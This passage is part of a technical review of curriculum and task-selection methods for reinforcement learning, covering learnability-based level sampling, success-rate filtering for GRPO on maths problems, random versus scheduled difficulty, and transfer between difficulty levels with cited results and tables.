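On JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues stored 100 levels and trained only on those. They compared this method with uniform sampling, level replay and ACCEL, mainly by worst-case score.

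With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success rates over all levels, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels for a wide range of cut-offs. It had made the robot more robust without improving its average much. In ordinary grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on a set of mazes designed by people, and Sampling For Learnability was ahead on the worst-case score. Its lead disappeared in mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, but remained in JaxNav maps with half the usual obstacles. It also beat uniform sampling and level replay in XLand-Minigrid, a grid game whose rules change from task to task. (ACCEL can't run there, because the tasks come from a fixed database.)

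Sampling For Learnability also beat all the other methods with four robots in JaxNav, but that comparison gave every method the same number of updates, not the same computing time. A run took about 25 hours with Sampling For Learnability and 18 with ACCEL on the same type of machine. In the single-robot and XLand-Minigrid experiments, the researchers adjusted the length of training so that the computing time matched.

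Rutherford and colleagues also tested a version of their method, Sampling For Learnability, that scores levels by regret itself, roughly 1 − p, instead of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. With only solvable levels, this version matched the original in single-robot JaxNav on both the worst-case score and hand-designed levels. When they allowed impossible levels, it performed poorly because it picked those first.

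So the experiment is evidence that the regret estimates were poor, and that p(1 − p) gives much of the same benefit without anyone needing to know which levels are solvable. It isn't evidence against training on high-regret levels itself. Two other results fit this explanation. Replacing Maximum Monte Carlo with learnability also improved level replay and ACCEL, and Mead and colleagues later got better results from replay by using a better estimate of regret.

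Rutherford and colleagues also tested other ways of scoring levels. Giving equal weight to every level that the policy solved only some of the time did worse than p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a level, but still beat all the regret-based methods on JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from leaving out levels that the policy always or never solves. Moving the score's peak from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 gave the best result on JaxNav, and moving it to 0.99 gave a poor one. Favouring the hardest of the sometimes-solved levels matched p(1 − p) on JaxNav but struggled on XLand-Minigrid. Favouring the easiest did much worse on JaxNav and came closest to p(1 − p) on XLand-Minigrid. The best part of the middle range seems to depend on the environment.

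In its current form, the method works only when each attempt either succeeds or fails. For graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns from repeated attempts, but they did not test this.

The method also needs fast simulation. With the JaxNav settings, choosing levels takes 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million simulated steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. Choosing levels still added only about 10 per cent to the running time compared with uniform sampling, because the simulator runs thousands of levels at once on a graphics processor and the choosing phase involves no weight updates. Generating a language model's attempts cannot be sped up in this way.

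### Filtering problems for language models

DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, uses the simplest filter for language models, the dynamic sampling described earlier. Bae and colleagues studied narrower filters, which keep a problem only if the model's success rate over 16 attempts is within a chosen band. They test problems until they have 16 for the update.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after first training it on 1,100 worked solutions. The table shows the model's average score on five sets of maths problems.

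| Problems kept | Average score (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 26.3 |
| All except those with no right answers | 24.9 |
| All except those with no wrong answers | 24.2 |
| Only those with both right and wrong answers | 27.3 |
| Success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

The score rises fairly steadily as the band narrows, which is better evidence than any one comparison in the table. The results for one-sided filters are odd. Removing only the problems the model never answered correctly lowered the score by 1.4 points, although those problems should contribute nothing. One explanation is that Bae and colleagues also gave small rewards for the format and language of an answer, so a group of answers that were all wrong could still change the model. Another is noise, since a single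 problem on AIME, one of the five sets, changes that set's score by 3.3 points and the overall average by almost 0.7.

Bae and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 39.6 with ordinary GRPO, 39.9 with only the problems that had mixed results, and 41.8 with the band from 0.3 to 0.7.

Narrow bands waste many attempts. If the number of right answers out of 16 were spread evenly from 0 to 16, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 would keep 3 of every 17 problems, and the band from 0.3 to 0.7 would keep 7. In the experiments, the narrowest band passed ordinary GRPO's best score in less than half as many updates, but filling its batches took so many attempts that training took longer overall.

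**Aiming at a success rate.** AdaRFT, the method in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, chooses problems before the model attempts them, so it discards nothing. Each batch consists of the problems whose fixed difficulty scores are closest to a target T. After the batch, the target changes according to the share R of right answers:

T ← T + η tanh(α(R − 0.5))

Here η and α set the size and sensitivity of the change, tanh limits how far T can move at once, and T must stay within the range of the scores. With η = 5 and α = 2, a batch with 70 per cent correct answers raises T by about 1.9 points. The paper reports that the method cut training time by up to half, with the clearest gains when the training set contained mostly easy or mostly hard problems. It also reports that aiming for 50 per cent correct answers worked better than aiming for other percentages.

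A batch can average 50 per cent right answers without containing any problems of intermediate difficulty. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, GRPO learns nothing from any of them. Mahrooghi and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they compared their method, Goldilocks, with PCL, which picks problems with a predicted success rate near a target. PCL kept the average reward closer to 0.5, but Goldilocks produced far fewer groups in which all the attempts got the same result.

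Goldilocks draws eight problems at random and trains on the one with the largest predicted spread of scores. One time in five it picks a problem at random, so that the predictor also gets data on problems whose spread it has underestimated. On the set of more than three million questions mentioned earlier, this method raised the final accuracy of five models by 2.7 to 4.3 points over ordinary GRPO. The models reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28 to 64 per cent fewer updates. The gain was consistent when Mahrooghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with each method, with average accuracies of 44.5 per cent for Goldilocks and 40.3 per cent for GRPO.

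On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems that the model sees more often, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points. For the largest model, the tracker MoPPS scored highest at 38.9 per cent, compared with 36.0 for Goldilocks and 33.6 for ordinary GRPO.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applied sampling at the frontier of learnability to language models. Mahrooghi and colleagues group it with methods that identify unhelpful problems only after the model has attempted them, so it avoids training updates on those problems but still has to generate the attempts.

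### Large updates that don't raise the score

All these methods favour problems that cause large updates, but large updates need not be useful, as with the coin-toss questions. Yu and colleagues found this problem in practice when they trained models on a mixture of maths, programming and logic puzzles. They compared their method, PAC, with random sampling and with two methods, SEC and DUMP, that favour the subjects whose scores differ most on average from the group baseline, in either direction.

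For a model with 7 billion parameters, SEC reached 85 per cent accuracy on unseen logic puzzles, against 64 for random sampling, but 54 per cent on a 500-problem maths test, against 73 for random sampling. The overall averages were 43.5 for random sampling, 47.2 for SEC, 48.7 for DUMP and 51.7 for PAC, which also uses a measure of whether rewards have been rising. Without that measure, PAC's average fell to about 47, because it kept selecting logic puzzles after the model had stopped improving on them. The differences were smaller for a model with 32 billion parameters, where random sampling scored 55.6, DUMP 58.9 and PAC 60.0.

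Large laboratories have published little about choosing tasks in this way. Yu and colleagues at Alibaba note that the technical reports for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Tulu 3 describe reinforcement learning on mixtures of subjects but do not focus on adapting the mixture during training. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 among the systems that arrange a fixed set of tasks in order of increasing difficulty. Laboratories' actual practice may differ from what they publish.

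### Staying at medium difficulty or moving on

If problems of medium difficulty are the best to train on, a model trained only on them should do best. Li and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K.

Over an ordinary GRPO run, the average success rate on 1,495 tracked problems rose from 0.66 to 0.80. At the start, 270 problems were of medium difficulty, meaning a success rate between 0.375 and 0.625. By the end, only 56 of them were still in that band, along with 104 problems that had started outside it. The order of difficulty changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. A filter that picks medium problems once, before training, therefore ends up training mostly on problems that are no longer medium.

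Li and colleagues also report that 53 per cent of problems became easier and then harder, or the reverse, at least once, with both changes in success rate at least 0.125. Much of this is probably noise. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the difference between two success rates, each estimated from 32 attempts, has a standard error of 0.125. When they required changes of at least 0.25, only 5 per cent of problems reversed.

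They then compared four ways of training:

- ordinary GRPO on all the problems
- a fixed easy-to-hard order, based on success rates before training
- GRPO on the medium band only, where the model gets three to five of its eight current attempts right
- a staged method that starts with problems on which the model gets five to seven attempts right and moves through four harder bands, down to one to three right.

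The staged method moves to the next band when accuracy on 128 held-out problems from the current band stops improving. Each new stage starts from the best version of the model so far. The table shows average accuracy on the GSM8K test set over three runs.

| Training | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.614 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.644 |
| Medium band throughout | 0.645 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 0.652 |
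| Staged, after the moderately hard band (two to four right) | 0.659 |
| Staged, 100 updates into the hardest band (one to three right) | 0.641 |

Training only on the medium band was no better than ordinary GRPO, whereas Bae and colleagues found a gain from similar bands. One possible reason is that this model already got two thirds of its GSM8K attempts right, so ordinary GRPO may have wasted fewer attempts on problems the model could not solve.

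The moderately hard stage beat the medium band in all three runs, by 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points. The comparison is, if anything, unfair to the staged method, because for the first three methods in the list Li and colleagues report the best test accuracy at any point in the run, which they could identify only with hindsight. They chose the moderately hard checkpoint using the reserved problems.

The drop in accuracy in the hardest band, 1.3 to 2.2 points within 100 updates, is weaker evidence because similar drops happened without any change in difficulty. In one run on the medium band, test accuracy fell from 0.646 to 0.622 in 100 updates, and in another it fell from 0.647 to 0.614 in 150. Some of the decline in the hardest band may therefore come from training for too long.

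The experiment also can't separate the effect of a band from the effect of the bands before it. No run trained on the moderately hard band from the start, so its advantage could come partly from the easier stages. The bands overlap more than their definitions suggest, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a problem's success rate. A problem with a true success rate of 0.25 has about a 32 per cent chance of being answered correctly three to five times, and so counting as medium.

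### Reusing problems the model has mastered

As a model improves, more of its training problems become useless for GRPO because the model almost always solves them. Finding harder problems is expensive, so Kim and colleagues make the old ones harder with a method they call *failure-prefix conditioning*. They take one of the model's rare wrong answers to a mastered problem, cut it off partway through, and train the model to continue from there. The model has to detect the error in its reasoning and recover.

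A model that solves a problem 95 per cent of the time fails less than once, on average, in 16 attempts. If it instead starts from the opening of a wrong answer and succeeds only half the time, 16 attempts give about eight successes and eight failures to compare.

Kim and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The model attempted each problem 128 times:

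- It always solved 2,455 of the problems, so they yielded no wrong answer to use.
- It solved 2,147 of them between 121 and 127 times, and these became the training set.
- It solved the other 2,898 at most 120 times.

For each training problem, the researchers cut one wrong answer at nine points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length. They estimated the success rate when continuing from each point and kept the opening with the rate closest to 0.5. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests after training on different sets of problems.

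| Training problems | Average accuracy (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.6 |
| All of MATH | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 nearly mastered problems | 40.7 |
| The same problems, starting from wrong openings | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new problems that the model solves about half the time | 44.0 |

Ordinary training on the nearly mastered problems achieved almost nothing, while starting from wrong openings worked as well as finding new problems of medium difficulty. This supports the idea that GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures, but that the problem itself need not be of medium difficulty. The exact success rate mattered little. Openings chosen for success rates of 0.25 and 0.75 gave 44.2 and 43.9 per cent, and cutting every wrong answer off halfway gave 44.3 per cent.

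The model also became better at recovering from mistakes. When Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30 per cent of a wrong answer to problems that it could solve, the original model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points and the trained model's by 6.5. However, the first 30 per cent of a right answer raised the trained model's accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original, which suggests that training also made the model less likely to build on correct reasoning.

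Adding the 2,898 less reliable problems to the training set reduced the average from 44.5 to 42.3 per cent, and Kim and colleagues do not know why. Collecting new wrong answers from the improved model and training again raised the average to 45.0 per cent.

Finding the rare failures took 960,000 attempts, 128 at each of 7,500 problems, not counting those from the nine cutting points. The number of attempts needed to find each failure rises as the model improves. Kim and colleagues expect the method to matter most for the strongest models, but they tested only one small model, for which new problems of medium difficulty were still easy to find.

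## The case for sampling at random

Supporters of random sampling doubt that ranking tasks by difficulty, and keeping the ranking up to date, is worth the work. A broad mix already contains easy tasks that provide the first rewards, medium tasks that the learner sometimes solves, and hard tasks that it can learn to solve later. Uniform sampling has also performed well against environment design. In single-robot JaxNav, for example, it matched the average success rates of more elaborate methods.

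### Five schedules with equal numbers of updates

In March 2026, Mordig and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zürich, reported a direct test of this view on six open models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A program generated the problems, so the researchers could set the difficulty exactly and the models could not have met the same problems before. There were three kinds:

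- *Chained arithmetic proofs*, where each step uses the result of the one before. Joshua has 15 metres of rope, gets 14 more, and then has 5 metres more than Alex, so it takes two steps to find that Alex has 24. The models trained on one to five steps and took tests with up to 18.
- *Sums*, where the model adds up what several people own. Training used 2 to 10 people and the tests up to 19.
- *Knights and knaves*, where each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model works out who is who from their statements. Training used 3 to 6 islanders and the tests up to 10.

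Every schedule had the same number of updates. The table shows how each one divided its training on the chained problems among the different lengths, calculated from the schedules' definitions. The final phase lasts twice as long as the others, so even the schedules that use one length at a time don't train equally on all lengths.

| Schedule | One-step problems (per cent of training) | Five-step problems (per cent of training) |
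| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling throughout | 20 | 20 |
| One length at a time, from short to long | 17 | 33 |
| One length at a time, from long to short | 33 | 17 |
| Start with one step and add longer problems | 41 | 7 |
| Start with five steps and add shorter problems | 7 | 41 |

The schedules varied the mix of problems as well as their order, and the share of five-step problems ranged from 7 to 41 per cent. None consistently beat random sampling across the models and kinds of problem, with either GRPO or supervised training. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave similar results on the chained problems.

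The next table shows GRPO results on the longest test problems, where "easy to hard" means one length at a time, from short to long.

| Test problems and model | Untrained (per cent) | Random sampling (per cent) | Easy to hard (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chains of 11 or more steps, Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Chains of 11 or more steps, Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Chains of 11 or more steps, Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
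| Chains of 11 or more steps, Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Sums of 16 or more numbers, Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Sums of 16 or more numbers, Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| Sums of 16 or more numbers, Qwen3 0.6B | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training raised accuracy by up to 77 points, while the choice between these two schedules changed it by at most 2. Each figure for the chains comes from 1,024 test problems, so sampling error alone is about 1.4 points when accuracy is 27 per cent. A test of this size could detect a five-point gain but not a one-point gain. The reported error bars come from resampling the test problems, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the same schedule were run again.

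The models' answers were also very similar in length across schedules. Mordig and colleagues suggest this may explain the equal accuracy, since changing the order of problems did not make the models reason for longer.

The knights-and-knaves result is weaker evidence because training improved the models less on these puzzles, and a schedule has little chance to make a difference when the model learns little. The runs were also short, at about 40 batches of 256 problems compared with 192 batches for the chains. All the schedules in the study were fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover rules that adapt to the model's success rate.

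### How a random mix orders itself

Random sampling can produce an easy-to-hard progression without a schedule, an effect that Huang and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. Their formula for the size of an update shows how this happens. Take a problem that requires L operations, and let Δ be roughly the learner's chance of choosing the right operation at one step (more exactly, how far this chance exceeds that of an unrelated wrong choice). Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is about Δᴸ, and once the learner clearly prefers the right operation to the others,

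update from problems of length L ∝ Δᴸ (1 − Δ)

The factor Δᴸ is tiny when the learner almost never completes the problem, and 1 − Δ is tiny when it has almost nothing left to learn. Here is the formula for three lengths:

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.031 | 0.0002 | below 0.000000001 |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

At first, nearly all the learning comes from five-step problems. It raises Δ, because every length uses the same skill, and the fifteen-step problems begin to contribute. By the time Δ reaches 0.98, the 45-step problems contribute too. (The table uses the same Δ for every length. In the theory, Δ is lower for longer problems, because the learner has more operations to choose from.)

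For a given length, the formula is largest at Δ = L/(L + 1), where the success rate is 40 per cent for five steps and 37 per cent for 45. A model trained on a random mix therefore learns mostly from problems of intermediate difficulty without anyone selecting them, though it also spends attempts on all the others.

Large gaps between lengths stall this progression, because the learner has almost nothing left to learn from the current length by the time it starts learning from the next. Huang and colleagues calculate the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next, in a mix where each length is R times the previous one. Let d be the number of possible states, and C the longest problem that an untrained learner can certainly learn from final rewards alone. If R grows with d, the wait grows roughly as dᶜ⁻¹. If R is a constant, the wait grows at most as d to the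 power (1 − C/(C + R))C − 1. With C = 6, the exponent is 5 when R grows with d and at most 1 when R = 3.

One test used a small network that had to track a state with 96 possible values. When trained on a single length at a time, it learned five-step problems almost perfectly but got stuck on those with 15 or 45 steps. With a mix of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on each length quickly led to progress on the next. With a mix of 5 and 35 steps, the network never made progress on the 35-step problems.

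In the multiplication experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 updates when trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when trained on only five-digit numbers. It progressed steadily through a mix of all lengths from three to nine digits but stalled when the mix contained only three, six and nine digits. The larger Qwen3-4B progressed smoothly with 4, 6 and 10 digits but not with 4, 10 and 18, so a mix can skip some lengths if the jumps are modest.

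The theory explains why random sampling can work, but it doesn't rule out that a schedule would work better. Huang and colleagues did not compare the mixes with schedules, and a schedule that skipped problems too hard for the model might teach it the same things in fewer attempts. In their theory, problems also differ only in length. They acknowledge that hard problems in practice may need rare skills that easy ones don't teach, in which case success on easy problems would not make the hard ones learnable.

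### Evidence from supervised training

Several larger comparisons of task orderings come from supervised training, which doesn't need easy problems to provide a first reward. Huang and colleagues prove that supervised training can learn problems too long for an untrained reinforcement learner, because it gives feedback at every step. A finding that order is unimportant in supervised training is therefore weaker evidence that it is unimportant in reinforcement learning.

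*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared thousands of orderings on standard benchmark data. The training set grew over time, adding easy examples first, hard examples first or examples in random order. Random order did as well as the others or better, so any benefit came from the growing set. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the data were noisy.

In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,000 maths problems by ten measures from five families: the difficulty of the problem itself, how surprising the model finds the text, its confidence, its uncertainty, and how much its results vary between attempts. They trained three models on each ordering and its reverse, and tested them on five sets of 512 problems. No ordering was best for every model and test. When they sorted by number of reasoning steps, easy-to-hard beat hard-to-easy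 on four of the five tests for Gemma3-4B, but on only one each for Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

Jia and colleagues conclude that order matters but that the best direction depends on the model and the task. On the GSM8K word problems, Llama scored 70.9 per cent with the longest solutions first, 62.5 with shuffled data and 60.4 with the shortest first. On ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, 52 of the 60 sorted runs beat the shuffled baseline, and often an order and its reverse both did. But on MATH, none of Mistral's 20 sorted runs beat it. An easy-to-hard progression can't explain a gain that also appears when the order is reversed. The shuffled runs may have scored low on ASDiv and high on MATH by chance.

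*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) found that a different approach worked best on each of three tasks. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on the same amount of data. The half-and-half schedule follows the easy-to-hard order but replaces half of each stage's examples with random ones.

| Task | Easy to hard | Half and half | Random |
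| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Programming | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

Ding and Ye found that training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles kept improving the model on easier ones, so a model loses little if its training ends with only hard puzzles. This effect was much weaker for the other two tasks.

### Why E2H Reasoner gained and the arithmetic models did not

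E2H Reasoner, the easy-to-hard method of Parashar and colleagues, beat random sampling by up to 10 points with Qwen 1.5B on problems harder than any in training, while Mordig and colleagues found no consistent gain on such problems. In the table comparing the two studies, the second column gives the untrained model's average success rate over the levels used in its training. The last two columns give the gain over random sampling on the harder test problems, first for training on one level at a time and then for the best of the three Gaussian schedules.

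| Task and model | Untrained success (per cent) | Gain, one level at a time (points) | Gain, best Gaussian (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, Qwen 1.5B | 1 | −1.9 | +4.7 |
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B | 6 | +3.4 | +10.0 |
| MATH, Qwen 1.5B | 27 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Sums, Llama 3.2 1B | 36 | −1 | not tested |
| Chains, Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | +1 | not tested |
| Sums, Llama 3.2 3B | 75 | −2 | not tested |
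| Chains, Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 0 | not tested |

The evidence best supports scarce early rewards as the explanation. Gains were largest on Blocksworld and Countdown, where the untrained model almost always failed. Parashar and colleagues found much smaller gains on MATH, where the same model, trained with the same three Gaussian schedules, started at 27 per cent. Their gains were also small on GSM8K and AQuA, where the model started at 68 and 41 per cent.

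The success rate over the whole mix seems to matter more than the rate on the hardest tasks. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B added ten numbers correctly only 4 per cent of the time, but it reached 94 per cent with random sampling. It could already solve 59 per cent of sums of up to six numbers, so it got plenty of rewards from the start.

Mordig and colleagues tested an easy-to-hard schedule that trains on one difficulty level at a time. This kind of schedule also did not reliably beat random sampling in the E2H experiments, where it helped on Countdown, hurt on Blocksworld and made no difference on MATH. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mordig and colleagues did not test a Gaussian schedule, which might have done better on their problems, though some of those problems left little room for improvement.

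**Training budget.** The E2H runs used 12,800 problems each, and the runs on chained arithmetic used about 49,000. A longer run gives random sampling more time to reach the hard levels, which fits Wu's finding that easy-to-hard order helps when time is short. Measured in updates, however, the E2H runs were longer, with 1,600 small updates, while the chained-arithmetic runs processed only 192 large batches. Neither study varied the budget alone.

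*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a designed curriculum with random sequences of simulated environments, using 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps per environment. With the designed curriculum, the agent always solved the target environment. After random sequences, it succeeded 10 per cent of the time with the smallest budget and about 63 per cent with a larger one. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised the lower figure only to 13 per cent, so the choice of environments mattered much more than their order.

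**Type of task.** Blocksworld and Countdown require the model to search through alternatives, whereas the chains and sums need only a sequence of simple arithmetic steps. But search alone may not explain the difference, because knights-and-knaves puzzles also require trying out assumptions and backtracking, and no schedule consistently helped on them. This evidence is weak because the training runs on those puzzles were short.

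**Strength of the baseline.** Some of E2H's gains are measured against a random mix that did badly. Training LLaMA 3.2 3B on a random mix of MATH problems lowered its accuracy from 24.1 to 22.0 per cent on level 4 and from 13.6 to 10.2 per cent on level 5. The best Gaussian schedule reached 32.3 and 14.5 per cent, so most of its advantage on level 5 came from avoiding this drop. On Countdown, the same model scored slightly higher with a random mix than with E2H on five-number problems (47.9 against 46.5 per cent), but far lower on six-number problems (2.7 against 24.3 per cent), which neither run had trained on. In the arithmetic study, random sampling improved every model in the results table above, which made it a harder baseline to beat.

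## Whether skill learned at one difficulty carries over to another

Each of the four views assumes something about *transfer*, the effect that training on one task has on performance on another. The easy-first view assumes that skills carry over to harder tasks, while the view that favours the hardest tasks assumes that they carry over to easier ones, or at least that the agent keeps the skills it already has on those tasks.

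### How an update for one task affects another

A neural network uses the same weights for every task, so an update for one task also changes its behaviour on the others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for this in language models. Suppose the model trains on an answer y to problem x. The log-probability of an answer y′ to a different problem x′ then changes by about

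Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × A × K

Here η is the step size and A is how much better y scored than the average attempt. K, the dot product of the two gradients, measures how far the weight changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely. Reinforcing a right answer to one problem makes the answer to the other more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative.

The formula contains no term for difficulty, but difficulty affects A, which is 0 when every attempt at a problem fails. Updates from the easy problem still change the model's answers to the hard one, and if the change is harmful, the hard problem produces no update to correct it.

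### Ray interference

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed a very small example in which a learner faces two situations. In the first, only action 1 earns a reward, and in the second, only action 2 does. The policy has a separate weight for each situation and one shared weight that favours action 1 in both, so raising the shared weight helps in the first situation and hurts in the second.

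Let J₁ and J₂ be the two success rates, and write g₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). If the learner trains on both situations equally, the success rates change at the speeds

dJ₁/dt = 2g₁² − g₁g₂
dJ₂/dt = 2g₂² − g₁g₂

The first term is what a task gains from its own updates, and the second is what it loses to the other task's. Suppose the learner starts with a success rate of 0.5 on the first task and 0.05 on the second:

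1. The easy task often succeeds, so it produces large updates, which push the shared weight towards action 1.
2. The hard task rarely succeeds, so its own updates are too small to make up for this. Its success rate falls from 5 per cent to about 2.
3. When the easy task reaches about 96 per cent, its updates have become so small that the hard task starts to improve again.
4. The hard task now succeeds even less often than at the start, so it improves at less than a hundredth of the speed at which the easy task first did. Total performance barely moves for a long time.

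Schaul and colleagues show that performance on the hard task falls only if the tasks interfere with each other and if the amount the learner gets from a task depends on how well it already does on it. If each task had its own weights, the learner would improve slowly on the hard task but never get worse at it. Supervised learning removes the second condition because the training data contain the right action. The size of the update then depends on 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), where J is performance on the task, so the hard task gets the larger update from the start.

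In the simulations, progress almost stopped for a while in about a fifth of the reinforcement-learning runs. These plateaus were more likely when the starting success rates were more unequal. With eight interfering tasks, the time needed to escape grew exponentially from one plateau to the next.

### Hard problems mixed with easy ones

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Given 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used set of 17,000 maths problems, the model solved fewer than half of them even once. They collected 256 hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, then trained it with GRPO either on these alone or on a mixture of these and 256 easy problems, which it solved about 30 per cent of the time.

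Training on the mixture of easy and hard problems raised pass@32 on the hard problems faster at first than training on hard problems alone, but the score soon levelled off at a lower value. When the easy problems were replaced with even easier ones, which had a success rate of about 60 per cent, the model solved even fewer hard problems.

A smaller experiment trained a model on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. The easy problem's text was either very similar to the hard problem's or the least similar, and both easy problems were equally easy for the model. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it got no reward until a lucky success, and then learned quickly. Adding the dissimilar easy problem made learning the hard one much slower, as the model mastered the easy problem while its performance on the hard one stagnated. The paper is inconsistent about the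 similar problem. According to the main text, adding it sped up learning slightly, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone.

This pattern fits ray interference, but Qu, Setlur and colleagues did not measure how updates for one problem affected the other. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems and tracked the probability each model gave to correct answers written by its starting version. These probabilities fell, and they fell by more per update as training went on. Average accuracy on four maths tests rose steadily, but pass@256 dropped below the starting model's after about 300 updates.

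The fall in pass@256 is better evidence of harm than the fall in the probability of old answers. Old answers can become less likely because the model has replaced one correct solution with another, but a lower pass@256 means that it no longer solves some problems even in 256 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems with a low success rate and also preserves the model's earlier behaviour. Under SELF, pass@k at large k kept rising. Since SELF combines two changes, the result doesn't show how much came from leaving out the easy problems.

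### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) uses hints to make up for the missing rewards on hard problems. Each hint is the opening of a human-written solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues choose the shortest opening that lets the starting model succeed at least once, or a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution if none works. The model then trains on equal numbers of hard problems with and without the hint.

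POPE uses the human solution only as a starting point. The reward depends on the model's own continuation, so the model never trains to copy the human text. Bu and colleagues studied a similar method with shrinking hints, but POPE's hint stays the same length throughout.

The table shows the results in per cent. AIME and HMMT are competition tests, and HMMT is usually the harder one.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
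| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

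Hints preserved most of the progress on the hard set even with four times as many easy problems in training. But the first two columns measure performance on problems the model trained on. Although the easy problems interfered with the hard training problems, adding them made the model better at new competition maths problems, raising accuracy on AIME from 49.6 to 57.2 and then 61.9 per cent. Qu, Setlur and colleagues attribute this improvement to the easy problems being about as difficult as the test. With 1,000 easy problems, the hints made no difference on AIME and added 3.4 points on HMMT.

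Some of the loss on the hard set may also be due to dilution. Hard problems make up only about a fifth of the larger mixture, so unless that run was five times as long, the model made far fewer attempts at each one. The researchers picked the hard problems because the model had failed them 128 times, yet fresh attempts sometimes succeeded (0.6 per cent in the first row), which is presumably how training without hints could get started.

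The hints seem to work because the model goes back over them. When Qu, Setlur and colleagues told the model not to restate or revisit any part of the hint, it did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them. A model trained to copy the full human solutions before reinforcement learning did much worse than either, scoring 2.0 per cent on the hard set and 33.9 per cent on AIME, below the untrained model.

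*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites problems that the model can't solve into easier versions and chooses among them as the model improves. Up to 18.9 per cent of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for earlier methods.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Earlier studies of transfer between difficulty levels reached conflicting conclusions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, list one that found easy training data almost as good as hard data for hard tests, and another that found the hardest data best. Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ratings of difficulty were part of the problem, so they estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using item response theory. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly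 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

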